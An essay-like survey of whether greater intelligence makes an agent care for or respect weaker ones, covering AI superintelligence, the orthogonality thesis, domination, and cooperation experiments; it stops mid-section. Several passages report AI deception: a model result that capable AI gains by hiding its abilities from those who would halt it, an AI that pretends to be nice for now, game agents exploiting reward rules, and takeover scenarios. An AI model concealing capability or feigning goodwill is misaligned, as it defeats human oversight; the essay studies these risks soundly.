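# How differences in intelligence affect shared interests and respect between agents

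## What would it mean for a very capable agent to share or respect a weaker agent's interests?

An agent is anything that pursues goals, such as a person, an animal, a company, or arguably a computer program. Agents often live alongside others far more capable than themselves, as children do with their parents and livestock with farmers. Moral and political philosophers have mostly asked what the stronger agent owes the weaker one. One can also try to predict whether the stronger agent will want what the weaker one wants, give its interests any weight, or leave it alone, and what would cause it to do so. Most recent writing on this prediction question concerns artificial intelligence (AI), especially superintelligence, an agent far more capable than any human in practically every field.

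Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said in 1970 that if people were lucky, computers might "decide to keep us as pets". *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) treats the remark as a warning. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) recounts that Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, liked the idea. The comparison is confusing partly because keeping a pet mixes several relations. A good owner is fond of the dog, doesn't share its goals, and decides when it goes out.

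### Capability and power

*A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (Legg and Hutter, 2005) defines intelligence as "an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Capability is a plainer word for this ability and doesn't suggest a test score. The definition covers how well an agent achieves its goals but leaves open what those goals are.

Power is more local than capability. It is what an agent can bring about in its current situation, with the tools, money, allies and legal standing it has. A brilliant prisoner can have less of it than a dull king with a loyal army. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that human power comes from tools rather than raw intelligence, and that the notion of superintelligence fails once capability is separated from power. The distinction is right, but it is less reassuring than it may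 seem, because acquiring tools, money and allies is itself a skill, and an agent that achieves its goals across many environments will probably be good at it. A long lead in capability should therefore turn into power over time unless something prevents it.

A very capable agent could have a reason to respect a weaker agent's interests if it depends on that agent. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) uses a game-theoretic model to separate an AI's capability from its independence. Capability is how much of its goal the AI achieves per unit of resources. Independence is the fraction of its productivity that survives if people stop supplying labour, institutions and infrastructure. An AI with zero independence would produce nothing without those supplies, however capable it was. Mohseni proves that, for an AI that gives people no weight, raising capability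 alone does not change whether some division of resources leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other. This is because extra capability multiplies what the AI gains from cooperating and what it could get alone by the same factor. Raising independence, however, can eliminate every such division.

A weaker agent's leverage is whatever it can withhold from the stronger agent or cause that agent to lose. A capability gap is a difference so large that the weaker agent cannot predict, check or resist the stronger one with its own intelligence alone. Such a gap usually reduces the weaker agent's leverage, but the weaker agent can keep its leverage for a while. For example, people who have no idea what a machine is planning may still own the power station that supplies it.

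### Shared goals, care and respect

A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with other goals, as most people want money. Two agents share a terminal goal if there is one state of the world that both want for its own sake. Two princes who each want the throne for themselves do not share a goal in this sense, because they want different people to be king, and their goals conflict. A shared interest is looser, since it is any outcome that both agents prefer, even if for different reasons, as a landlord and a tenant both want the roof to hold.

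*Welfare and Rational Care* (Darwall 2002) describes care as wanting what is good for someone for that person's own sake. Someone can want another person's good out of habit or whim without caring about that person. Respect, for Darwall, is a response to the other's standing as an agent with a will. When a toddler refuses to eat broccoli, the refusal matters to the parent only as evidence that eating it would make the child miserable. Once the child is a competent adult, the refusal counts in its own right, and a parent who still considers only the child's good is being paternalistic.

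For agents in general, care means giving another agent's welfare weight in one's own terminal goals. Respect means leaving another agent its own choices and holdings even when overriding them would serve one's goals. Darwall ties respect to the capacity for free agency but allows that people might care, for its own sake, about a species or a place with no desires at all, so care can extend to things that respect cannot. This difference is awkward for weaker agents, since a superintelligence might regard adult humans roughly as parents regard a toddler, worth looking after but not worth consulting. Darwall's account doesn't force that conclusion, because grown children earn respect by being competent to run their own lives, and they remain competent when a more intelligent agent appears.

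Kant thought people need both love and respect, and he compared the two to attraction and repulsion between bodies. *Kant and the Balance of Moral Forces* (Sanchez Borboa, 2023) reads this odd comparison as a serious argument that people who only loved one another would collapse into a single mass, morally speaking, while people who only respected one another would drift apart. Marcia Baron, another Kant scholar, thinks the comparison exaggerates the opposition between love and respect. Even so, both extremes are familiar, as in a smothering parent or a neighbour who is correct but indifferent.

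An agent may leave another alone only because interfering would be dangerous or take a lot of resources. To an observer, this prudence can look like principled respect for a very long time.

### The forester and the birds

Suppose a forester is free to cut down an old wood at any time. Birds nest in it, and we can assume for simplicity that they only want the wood to remain standing. Cutting it down would take a crew with axes a month and bring a small profit, and the birds would fly at the men's faces. The forester leaves the wood standing. A visitor who watched for ten years could not tell why, because a forester who cared about the birds would behave the same way as one who thought the profit wasn't worth the trouble.

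Then someone invents a felling machine with a closed cab. It clears the wood in a morning, and no bird can get at the driver.

| Why the forester held back | What happens once felling is cheap | What happens if the birds would thrive better in another wood |
|---|---|---|
| Same terminal goal: wants the old wood standing, for its own sake | The wood stands | The birds stay or go; the forester minds only about the wood |
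| Same outcome, different reason: the birds eat caterpillars that spoil the growing timber | The wood falls as soon as cut timber is worth more than another year's growth | The birds stay while there are caterpillars to eat |
| Care for the birds | The forester weighs their loss against the profit, and may fell after the chicks have flown | The forester moves them, willing or not |
| Respect for the birds' hold on their nests | The wood stands, and the profit doesn't settle the matter | The forester leaves the choice to the birds |
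| Prudence: dislikes getting pecked | The wood falls that morning | The forester has no reason to think about it |

The forester who shares the birds' terminal goal may not be their safest protector. If the birds began stripping bark and killing the trees, this forester would get rid of them. Sharing an agent's goal gives one a reason to protect the goal, but not necessarily the agent. The philosopher Carlsmith makes a similar point in *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024) about utilitarianism, the view that one should bring about as much welfare as possible. An agent with enough power that followed this view to its limit would dismantle existing people to make room for something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

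Whether an agent's care protects a weaker agent depends on how strong it is relative to the stronger agent's other goals. Mohseni represents an AI's care for people as a weight α between 0 and 1, with the remaining weight, 1 − α, on the AI's own goal. In the forester's case, suppose felling the wood reduces the birds' welfare by 50 units, and the machine raises the forester's profit from 5 units to 80. The forester spares the wood if α × 50 is more than (1 − α) × profit, which means α must exceed profit ÷ (profit + 50). That threshold is 5/55, or about 0.09, before the machine and 80/130, or about 0.62, afterwards. A forester whose α is 0.3 would seem kind for years, then fell the wood once the machine arrived, even though α had not changed. The particular numbers have no meaning apart from the choice of units, as Mohseni concedes of the model, but higher profit raises the required weight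 whatever the units. If profit could grow without limit, the required weight would approach 1.

Respect doesn't weaken in the same way when the stronger agent has to give up more, which makes it attractive to the weaker agent. It still has limits in practice, since most people would cross a neighbour's fence to stop a murder. It also promises less than care does. A respectful forester who leaves the nests alone need not feed the birds in a hard winter, and may buy and clear every unoccupied wood for miles around. Carlsmith imagines a sect of kind, scrupulously law-abiding people whose one great wish is to make paperclips. They are cleverer and better organised than everyone else, and through honest trade they come to own almost everything. Everyone else keeps an ample, secure backyard, and most of the resources of the future go into paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic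 waste, but a very different kind of wrong from killing neighbours and taking their things. That seems right, and it means that people who ask whether a superintelligence would "respect human interests" should say whether they mean leaving humans a secure backyard or also serving human interests with the rest of the future's resources.

### Domination

With the machine in the yard, each of these foresters has the same power over the birds. Political philosophers in the republican tradition call the birds' position domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) gives the modern republican definition as discretionary power to interfere with another's choices, whether or not the holder uses it. The standard example is a slaveholder who chooses to leave the enslaved alone. Philip Pettit, the leading theorist of this school, adds that the power must be arbitrary, meaning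 that nothing forces its holder to track the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them.

Sparrow concludes that, on this definition, a superintelligence with nothing but goodwill would still dominate humanity, because the only thing stopping it from harming people would be that it doesn't want to. Sparrow argues that freedom requires an AI that could not act against people's interests, but it is doubtful that anyone could build such an AI, or that it would count as an agent.

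Luck replies that the same argument applies to God. A perfectly good and all-powerful being would have the power over people that Sparrow objects to, so the argument implies that people should hope no such being exists. Readers who disagree must reject a premise. Luck also doubts the point about agency, because most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun and are still agents.

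A more everyday objection is that the definition counts too many people as dominating others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of gentle giants who could overpower anyone in the room and carers who could throw a patient down the stairs but never would. Pettit partly accepts this result, holding that in a state of nature loving parents dominate their children just as cruel ones do. One way to narrow the definition is to count only what people can do without penalty. Laws against abuse then reduce domination in the home, even though abuse remains physically possible.

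But that repair needs someone who can impose the penalty, and a capability gap means that the weaker side can't. So if the stronger agent has any power over weaker ones, it dominates them more or less by definition, however kind it is. Whether unused power is wrong in itself is still disputed. Most of the argument about AI is about a separate question, which is how the stronger agent will use its power.

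### The two theses

One school holds that a large gap leads to divergence or domination unless someone builds care into the stronger agent. The strongest form of the argument doesn't assume malice. Almost any level of capability can be combined with almost any terminal goal (the orthogonality thesis), so nothing guarantees that the stronger agent wants what the weaker one wants. Even agents with very different terminal goals tend to want the same means, such as resources and freedom of action (instrumental convergence), which brings them into conflict. The weaker agent can protect its interests only while it has leverage, and its leverage fades as the stronger agent learns to do without it. After that, any resources left to the weaker agent are a loss to a stronger agent that doesn't care about the weaker one. Mohseni's model formalizes this last step, but the fading of leverage is an assumption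 of the model, not a result.

Versions of this view are common. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) finds it plausible that an AI with enough intelligence would have more power than all of humanity, and could dominate people "if it wanted to". That condition matters a good deal. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks the arguments of people who debate AI risk into chains of reasoning. In fourteen chains, from twelve speakers, a superintelligence with the wrong goals displaces humanity. Six chains, from four speakers, start from the intelligence gap itself, reasoning that a vastly more intelligent entity can model and exploit people, who cannot control it, negotiate with it or contest what it does. The speakers in this study seem to rely on bad goals more often than on the gap alone.

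The opposing thesis is that intelligence, mutual need or prudence tends to bring regard for the weaker. In its best version, there are several separate reasons to expect this, and the weaker agent needs only one of them to hold. An agent that understands more might see reasons for caring that a less intelligent one misses. Even if it doesn't care, it may need the weaker agent. The economics writer Noah Smith, whom Mohseni cites, argues that people could keep well-paid work even if AI outdid them at every task, because the total amount of AI is limited. An agent that neither cares about the weaker one nor needs it may still have something to lose by mistreating it. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a greedy, misaligned AI that chooses between trading with humans and stealing from them, and finds that it cooperates when humanity can credibly punish theft. Another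 possibility, which Mohseni credits to Matthew Barnett, is that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them.

The two theses conflict less than their advocates sometimes suggest. In both formal models, an uncaring AI's behaviour depends on what humans can make it lose. They differ in emphasis, and the main disagreement is over whether that leverage lasts. Mohseni measures the loss humans can impose as a fraction of what the AI can produce, so for a loss of fixed size, that fraction shrinks towards zero as the AI grows. Carlsmith similarly notes that the practical rewards of tolerance often depend on the parties having roughly comparable power, but expects that humans and AI systems may pass through important stages where they do.

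### Why the answer matters

People may soon live beside AI systems more capable than they are, and they will have to decide what to rely on while those systems still depend on human labour, chips and electricity. During this period, we would expect the systems to behave well whatever their motives, even if they are only avoiding trouble. A long record of good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence than one would like of how they will behave once they no longer depend on people.

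Testing for capability may not help much either. Mohseni shows that if people would halt any system they knew to be highly capable, then under fairly mild conditions a capable system does better by hiding its ability. This holds for an uncaring system and also for a caring one that would rather keep running, so people could not infer a system's motives from the concealment.

What people should do also depends on whether they expect need, prudence or care to make AI systems respect their interests. If they rely on need, they should watch how much of what AI systems use still has to come from humans. If they rely on prudence, they have to preserve some way to penalize AI systems, and it has to grow stronger as the systems do. If they rely on care, it has to be strong enough to last even when respecting human interests means giving up more. It also has to survive copying and modification, since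 versions that keep more for themselves may spread faster than versions that give some away. Any promise to bind a stronger AI later has to be negotiated, and people will get better terms while they can still refuse to go on.

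## Does greater intelligence by itself make an agent care about others?

If greater intelligence made agents care about others, weaker agents would have little to worry about. Nobody would have to build the care in, and it would grow with the stronger agent's power. Many people may already partly believe this about machines. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an unspoken assumption that AI systems that perform better will also be more moral. Philosophers mostly discuss this assumption through the orthogonality thesis, which denies it.

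### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) compares intelligence and terminal goals to the two axes of a graph on which almost every point is a possible agent. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A search for the best plan works in much the same way whatever the plan is for, so a highly intelligent agent could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom allows a few exceptions, such as that a very unintelligent agent might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and that an intelligent agent that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

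In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. He imagines aliens who offer people a fortune for every paperclip they make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many, and they would still remember to eat. The weak form is that some possible mind would do the same planning without payment, because it wants paperclips. The strong form adds that such a mind need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient. The strong form would be false if, for example, the mind could keep wanting paperclips only by having a blind spot about how pointless they are, and that blind spot also made it a worse engineer.

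The weak form is enough to refute the claim that a superintelligence must be kind. Refuting the view that kind agents will outthink indifferent ones requires the strong form, because an indifferent mind could be possible but reason less well.

Neither form shows that an indifferent superintelligence is likely. Knowing that a chess grandmaster could poison people doesn't tell us how many do. Bostrom notes that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy. He also predicts that simple goals like counting sand would be easier to give an AI than humanlike values, but this is a guess about engineering that needs its own evidence.

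### Three routes to benevolence

Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways intelligence might make an agent kinder. The agent might find that kindness serves its own interests, acquire a lasting disposition to be kind, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They conclude that a highly intelligent AI can't be relied on to become kinder in any of these ways unless its designers arrange for it.

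Kindness often benefits the agent who shows it, and an intelligent agent is good at noticing when it does. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) describes a general version of this idea as a rival to its own view. The rival view is that a truly intelligent agent considers everyone it affects, because those effects bear on whether it can achieve its goals. The paper replies that the orthogonality thesis would be false if this were right, which is unlikely to persuade anyone who already doubts the thesis. A better reply is that the agent has this reason to consider others only as long as they can help or hinder its goals. Joshua Fox's short encyclopedia entry *Benevolence* says people cooperate because of immediate returns, reputation, and a society that punishes misbehaviour. Fox expects these to work on an AI only while humans have roughly equal power.

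Lincoln Cannon's *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010) describes a talk in which Fox used horses as an example. Horses can't do much to monitor, reward or punish people. Cannon objects that Fox overlooks the growing influence of the animal rights movement. But horses did nothing to bring that movement about, so it is poor evidence that kindness benefits those who show it. It is better evidence that some people come to value animals' welfare for its own sake.

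A lasting disposition is more promising, because an agent can gain by really becoming trustworthy. Bostrom points out that an agent may miss good deals if nobody can trust it to keep its side. It might therefore adopt keeping its word as a terminal goal and let others inspect its workings to confirm this. This requires that the other side has something worth trading for and can read the agent's motives. A large capability gap threatens both conditions. But an AI that adopted the goal before the gap opened would have a reason to keep it afterwards, since agents tend to protect their terminal goals.

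Yudkowsky illustrates agents' tendency to preserve their goals with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he would then kill people, which he now thinks would be bad. In general, an agent with goal U decides whether to switch to goal V by comparing how much U each choice would produce, without considering the merits of V. Fox uses this reasoning against the hope that an AI will undergo the moral shift Kant described, from being kind for advantage to valuing kindness for itself.

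An agent can sometimes have a selfish reason to adopt another agent's values. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) imagines an AI that wants only paperclips and is captured by a stronger AI that wants to preserve ecosystems. The captor, which can read its prisoner's goals, offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the prisoner adopts its goal. If the prisoner refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip it finds. The prisoner rewrites its own goal because doing so will lead to more paperclips. In this example, though, the weaker agent adopts the values of the stronger one.

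The argument that an agent will protect its goals assumes that the agent has definite goals and knows what they are. Lincoln Cannon doubts this, since animals and even ordinary computer programs have competing goals that adjust to context. Bostrom accepts that humans often let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know precisely what their values are. An AI with similarly unsettled goals could come to value human welfare for its own sake, but it could also stop valuing it, so unsettled goals alone don't make an AI likely to become kinder.

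### Do the arguments use two notions of intelligence?

Bostrom's definition of intelligence may make the orthogonality thesis too easy to defend. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon reconstruct the case for AI risk from two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. They accept both premises but think that each uses "intelligence" in a different sense. To escape human control, an AI would need general intelligence, the kind humans have, but more of it. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. General intelligence also includes the ability to ask whether the end is worth pursuing. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy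 it, and let the child win.

Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved program for the board game Go. People who worry about AI risk expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off and that killing everyone would improve its chances, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to assume that a program able to think far enough beyond the board to plan a bank robbery would stop before questioning its goal.

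Saying that the program has "only instrumental" intelligence doesn't explain why it couldn't consider the thought that something matters more than winning. Häggström replies that the program can consider this thought but may judge it false. If "matters more" means "matters more to this program", then nothing matters more than winning, and greater intelligence would make the program less likely to believe otherwise. If it means that something matters more by another standard, such as the amount of suffering in the world, the program can agree and keep trying to win, because it doesn't care about that standard.

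Humans do revise their goals after reflection, as Müller and Cannon stress. Häggström suggests that this may reflect confusion about what we want rather than intelligence. That is possible, but it is also a convenient belief for a defender of the thesis. Häggström admits that his reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that agents can have stable terminal goals, which is part of what is in dispute. The reply would fail if there were a standard that every good enough reasoner had to care about.

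### Moral facts

Many philosophers believe in objective moral truths, and some believe that recognizing one is enough to motivate a person to act on it. On a view that Müller and Cannon trace to Kant, greater rationality brings both better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it. On this view, a superintelligence built to make paperclips would give up that goal if it saw that the goal was wrong, just as it would give up a physics theory it saw was mistaken.

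Häggström points out that the argument that greater intelligence leads an agent to act morally depends on three contested claims. These are that objective moral truths exist (moral realism), that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that any such agent that knows them will act on them (a strong form of moral internalism). He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it.

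The combination of moral realism and internalism isn't a fringe position, though. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 percent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41 percent towards some form of internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 percent would hold both. The real share is probably lower, since Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. Many internalists claim only that moral judgements move people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

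Bostrom answers that an agent might plan superbly but lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral facts fully. He compares this agent to a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a person who cares about future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. This person may be irrational, but could still be excellent at scheduling every operation for a Tuesday.

Dung accepts strong internalism for the sake of argument and still denies that a superintelligence must be moral. A professor of ethics might write excellent papers and give sound advice, but feel no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but deny that the professor sincerely judges anything to be wrong. The professor may use "wrong" to mean "what other people call wrong". On this view, the professor fails to make moral judgements because the motivation is missing, not because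 the professor lacks intelligence. Similarly, if an AI declared that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, strong internalists could conclude that it had never made a real moral judgement, which Dung says "is not comforting".

The reply works against internalism as a view about what counts as a moral judgement, but less well against someone who thinks the AI lacks some actual knowledge. Yudkowsky considers the view that what is right must move anyone who understands it, and grants that it contradicts the orthogonality thesis. But suppose an AI can predict everything humans will think and say about right and wrong, and can build whatever it likes. Then anything it fails to understand does not reduce its power or make its victims safer. If the lack of understanding did make it worse at something, that would be evidence against the strong form of the thesis. Dung accepts this kind of challenge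 and holds that critics must show that some abilities require particular goals.

Even an AI that found the moral truth and obeyed it might not spare humanity. Carlsmith warns, for example, that if utilitarianism were true, the AI might dismantle people. According to Häggström, Bostrom proposed a compromise for the version of utilitarianism in which only pleasure matters. People would keep the Milky Way, and the AI would use the other galaxies to produce pleasure.

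*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) argues that ordinary traits people admire in one another, such as self-confidence, striving for excellence and demanding good reasons before accepting interference, would also be dangerous in an extremely powerful AI. The paper finds that the obvious alternative, an AI that obeys even against its own judgement, would be more likely to go along with malicious people.

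### Feeling what others feel

The philosopher David Pearce argues in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* that a "full-spectrum" superintelligence would be kind even without discovering a moral law. Sociopaths seem to be a counterexample, since they know their victims suffer and don't care. Pearce thinks their knowledge is incomplete, because they can represent what someone believes and will do without representing what that person's experience is like. Mirror-touch synaesthetes feel a touch on their own bodies when they watch someone touch another person. A full-spectrum superintelligence would have a far better version of this ability and would feel everyone's pain as its own, so it couldn't wantonly hurt anyone. On this view, selfishness is a kind of ignorance, because another person's pain is a fact about the world that a selfish agent doesn't fully grasp.

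Pearce is right that a mind with no idea what pain is like is missing something, but an AI may not need that knowledge to be powerful. In a comment under Pearce's essay, G Gordon Worley III objects that humans understand others with the same machinery they use to understand themselves, and that an AI may not work this way. Another commenter, defending Pearce, concedes that an AI with no feelings could "take over the world", though there would be kinds of experience it could never investigate. If so, Pearce may be right about full-spectrum minds, but that would not give humans much protection from minds without feelings.

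Sharing someone's pain is probably also not enough to make an agent care about them. Someone who is pained by a baby's crying can comfort the baby or shut the door. Pearce would presumably answer that a full-spectrum mind couldn't shut out the baby's pain, but it could still end the pain by painlessly killing the baby. Pearce also doesn't promise that people would survive as they are. Such a mind might rebuild a person's matter into a happier being, which seems caring but not respectful.

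So an agent may know what another feels without caring, and the knowledge is useful either way. Suppose the forester from the earlier example learns to understand the birds' calls. A forester who cares about the birds will know when a chick is in trouble. One who only wants to avoid being pecked can play a recording of a hawk on the morning of the felling to drive the birds away before the crew arrives.

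An AI can understand people without caring about them. Müller and Cannon describe AI researcher Steve Omohundro's scenario of a chess computer that studies its opponents' psychology to weaken their play. Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser can recognise when it would be useful to "pretend to be nice (for now)". Understanding people better would make a caring AI more helpful, but it would also make an uncaring one more persuasive, and both could talk about ethics equally well.

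### Does becoming intelligent require certain goals?

The philosopher Peter Railton makes perhaps the most serious argument against the strong form. As Dung reports it, learning to respond properly to evidence and to ethical considerations may have a common basis. If so, a designer couldn't easily remove the second ability without damaging the first. Railton cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths as support. On this view, an indifferent superintelligence would be possible but hard to make, and therefore unlikely.

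Dung replies that being good at moral reasoning isn't the same as having moral goals. This is true, but "responding" to an ethical consideration seems to mean more than being able to describe it. If Railton means that learners must be moved by such considerations to become generally intelligent, the distinction between ability and motivation doesn't refute the argument. Evaluating it would require looking at how intelligent agents develop.

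Human history offers a little support for a connection between intelligence and caring about others. In a popular summary of the paper, Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. But these scientists had similar brains and educations, and many had personal reasons to oppose the regime. Like the correlation between test scores and cooperation, this can't show how intelligence affects a very different kind of mind.

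AI systems give some evidence that greater intelligence does not by itself make an agent care about others. In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a rule that awards points, and the system learns to collect as many as it can. Dung notes that the same methods can make a system excellent at pursuing almost any such rule, including silly ones. Some game-playing systems have learned to go round in circles indefinitely because that earned more points than playing as intended. Greater skill did not make them pursue anything other than points. But these are narrow tasks, and Dung leaves open whether just any reward could produce the much wider abilities of a superintelligence, and how far the argument applies to systems that learn in other ways.

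Language models learn first from human writing. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) compares their judgements with the decisions of fictional machines at 13,058 moments in 783 works of science fiction. The models mostly disagreed with the machines and agreed with humans. The paper presents this as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis, arguing that general intelligence naturally brings common sense and that an AI that badly misread its instructions would be unlikely to become broadly powerful.

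This seems to misread the thesis, since the paperclip maximiser understands its instructions and human objections to them, and makes paperclips anyway. The models had also learned from human writing, and developers usually train commercial models further on human feedback, so their agreement with humans could come from training rather than intelligence. Experiments on whether more capable models cooperate more have the same problem. A fairer test would be to train systems towards kind, indifferent and hostile goals with similar data and computing power, then check whether the indifferent and hostile ones fell behind as they grew more capable.

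*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a better case from the same kind of system. It objects that stories about runaway AI assume an agent with one overriding goal, whereas living things have many values that balance one another and help them adapt. It also argues that language models get most of their values from the people whose texts they learn from. That is a good reason to doubt that a system trained this way would care only about paperclips. But the system's kindness would then depend on the texts it learned from, and people have written a great deal that is cruel. The paper notes that a model's answers to different prompts can seem to imply inconsistent values, so its kindness may depend on the prompt as well.

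Greater intelligence may still improve an agent's existing care for others. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) argues that any agent with limited resources has to trade off how many beings it considers against how thoroughly it works out their interactions. A more capable agent could do more of both, which fits the idea that care widens with intelligence. But how much of its capacity it devotes to others depends on its goals.

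Häggström, developing a suggestion by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, pictures an AI's goals moving through a space of possible goals as it reflects. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the goals could settle almost anywhere, and if the Tall Order holds, every intelligent agent ends up with the same morality. Between these extremes, there might be a modest number of places where goals could settle, some much better for humans than others. Designers would then have to find out which places are good and start the AI close enough to one of them for its goals to settle there.

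## How do people treat those less intelligent than themselves?

Humans are the only highly intelligent agents with a long record of dealing with less intelligent ones, so their behaviour is an obvious source of evidence. People behave considerably better in economists' games than in psychologists' studies of choices between human and animal lives. The games are between people with different test scores, where the gap is small and both players have the same power. In the choices between human and animal lives, the gap is enormous and humans hold nearly all the power.

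### Cooperation between unequal players

Most of these games are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the version the economists Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos use, each player earns 48 points if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 50 and the other player earns 12.

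In a single round, defecting earns a player more points whatever the other player does, but cooperating can earn more when rounds repeat. If each round has a three-in-four chance of leading to another, a match lasts four rounds on average. Against a partner who cooperates until the player defects, and then defects for good, cooperating throughout earns an average of 4 × 48 = 192 points, while defecting throughout earns 50 + 3 × 25 = 125.

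Groups with higher test scores seem to cooperate more. Jones (2008), in *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, pooled repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments that universities ran between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8 percent more often for every 100-point increase in their school's average score on the SAT, a college entrance test. Schools with high scores differ from others in many ways, though, so this doesn't isolate the effect of intelligence.

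In *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2018) sorted people by intelligence test score into groups that were otherwise similar. Both groups first cooperated at about the same rate. Cooperation then rose to nearly 100 percent among the higher scorers and declined among the lower scorers. When the experimenters made each match likely to end sooner, the difference between the groups disappeared.

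This looks more like skill than kindness. An abstract of the same team's work, posted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution as *Intelligence predicts cooperativeness better than conscientiousness does* (2019), reports that agreeable people cooperated more at first but that this effect wore off, while the effect of intelligence lasted. When there is only one round, so that nobody can retaliate, the effect of intelligence seems to reverse, judging by the title of *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game*.

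### Who gains when higher and lower scorers mix

*Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) reports an experiment in which 214 people in Heidelberg took a 36-question reasoning test. Two days later, about half played in sessions sorted by score, and the rest played in mixed sessions. Everyone changed partners at random after each match. Only the mixed sessions can show how higher scorers treat lower scorers, because the sorted sessions kept them apart.

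Mixing helped the lower scorers more than it hurt the higher scorers. Over the first 20 matches, players in the low-score sessions cooperated about 22 percent less often than players in the mixed sessions and earned about 5.6 points less, while players in the high-score sessions cooperated about 10 percent more often and earned about 2.5 points more. After that, the high-score sessions no longer had a significant advantage, but the low-score sessions were still behind. Lower scorers learned to cooperate faster in the mixed sessions, largely because people whose partners start by cooperating tend to start by cooperating with their next partner.

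After a partner defected, higher scorers in mixed sessions were less likely to cooperate again than higher scorers playing among themselves. Proto and colleagues attribute this to mistakes. A player who loses track of a plan may defect without meaning to, and lower scorers do this more often. In their model, forgiving strategies do worse as mistakes become more common, so players move towards harsher ones. The lower scorers may have become more careful in response, since VoxEU's *Cooperation among people with different cognitive skill levels* reports that they made fewer mistakes in mixed sessions than among themselves.

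People can be more forgiving of errors when they know that chance may have caused them. Proto and colleagues cite an experiment in which the experimenters randomly altered players' choices, and players who knew this became more lenient. Players are not as lenient when a lower-scoring partner makes an honest mistake, because it looks exactly like cheating and punishing it might make the partner concentrate.

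In the mixed sessions, nobody knew anyone's score, and only one participant guessed that intelligence affected the grouping. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2021) tested what happens when people do know. In half of its sessions, a line on the screen showed players their own score and roughly where their partner's score lay. Among the 100 people who played the prisoner's dilemma, this disclosure cut the odds of opening a match with cooperation by about 70 percent, although the difference mostly disappeared in later matches.

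Lambrecht and colleagues attribute the drop in cooperation to the higher scorers, whose odds of cooperating fell by more than 75 percent when they could see that their partner had scored lower. They report no significant change among the lower scorers, but their estimate for that group is also a large fall, of about 66 percent, and is too imprecise to rule out no change. So both sides may have become warier. The harm to the lower scorers is clearer, because their odds of cooperating with someone who defected rose by about 80 percent. The higher scorers didn't earn significantly more as a result.

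A higher scorer might defect to exploit a partner who seems naive, or to protect themselves from one who seems unreliable. The 2021 paper leaves both explanations open. In the published version, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024) describe the behaviour as a lack of trust.

The same experiment included a game in which the higher scorers were more generous. Two players earn nothing unless they settle on the same outcome, but each prefers a different one, like a couple who want to go out together but disagree about where. When the outcomes paid 48 to one player and 25 to the other, seeing the scores made higher scorers push harder for the outcome they preferred. When the split was 48 to 12, seeing the scores made them give way more often, and the lower scorers' odds of getting the 48 rose by 37 percent. Lambrecht and colleagues suggest that the more unequal split gave players more need of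 a rule for taking turns or giving way, and that they settled on favouring the lower scorer, perhaps as compensation. This is the nearest thing to consideration for a weaker player in these experiments, though the higher scorers gave up fairly little, since the alternative to accepting 12 points was often getting none.

In all of these games, lower scorers had the same moves as higher scorers. Even someone who had done badly on the reasoning test could defect and cut a cooperating partner's earnings from 48 points to 12. The experiments therefore show how people treat less intelligent partners who have far more leverage than animals do.

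### Is it because animals are less intelligent?

People commonly justify putting humans first by citing human reason, language and planning. If these abilities were the real reason, people should value a chimpanzee as much as a human with the same abilities. *Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) tested this prediction in six studies with 2,217 American participants.

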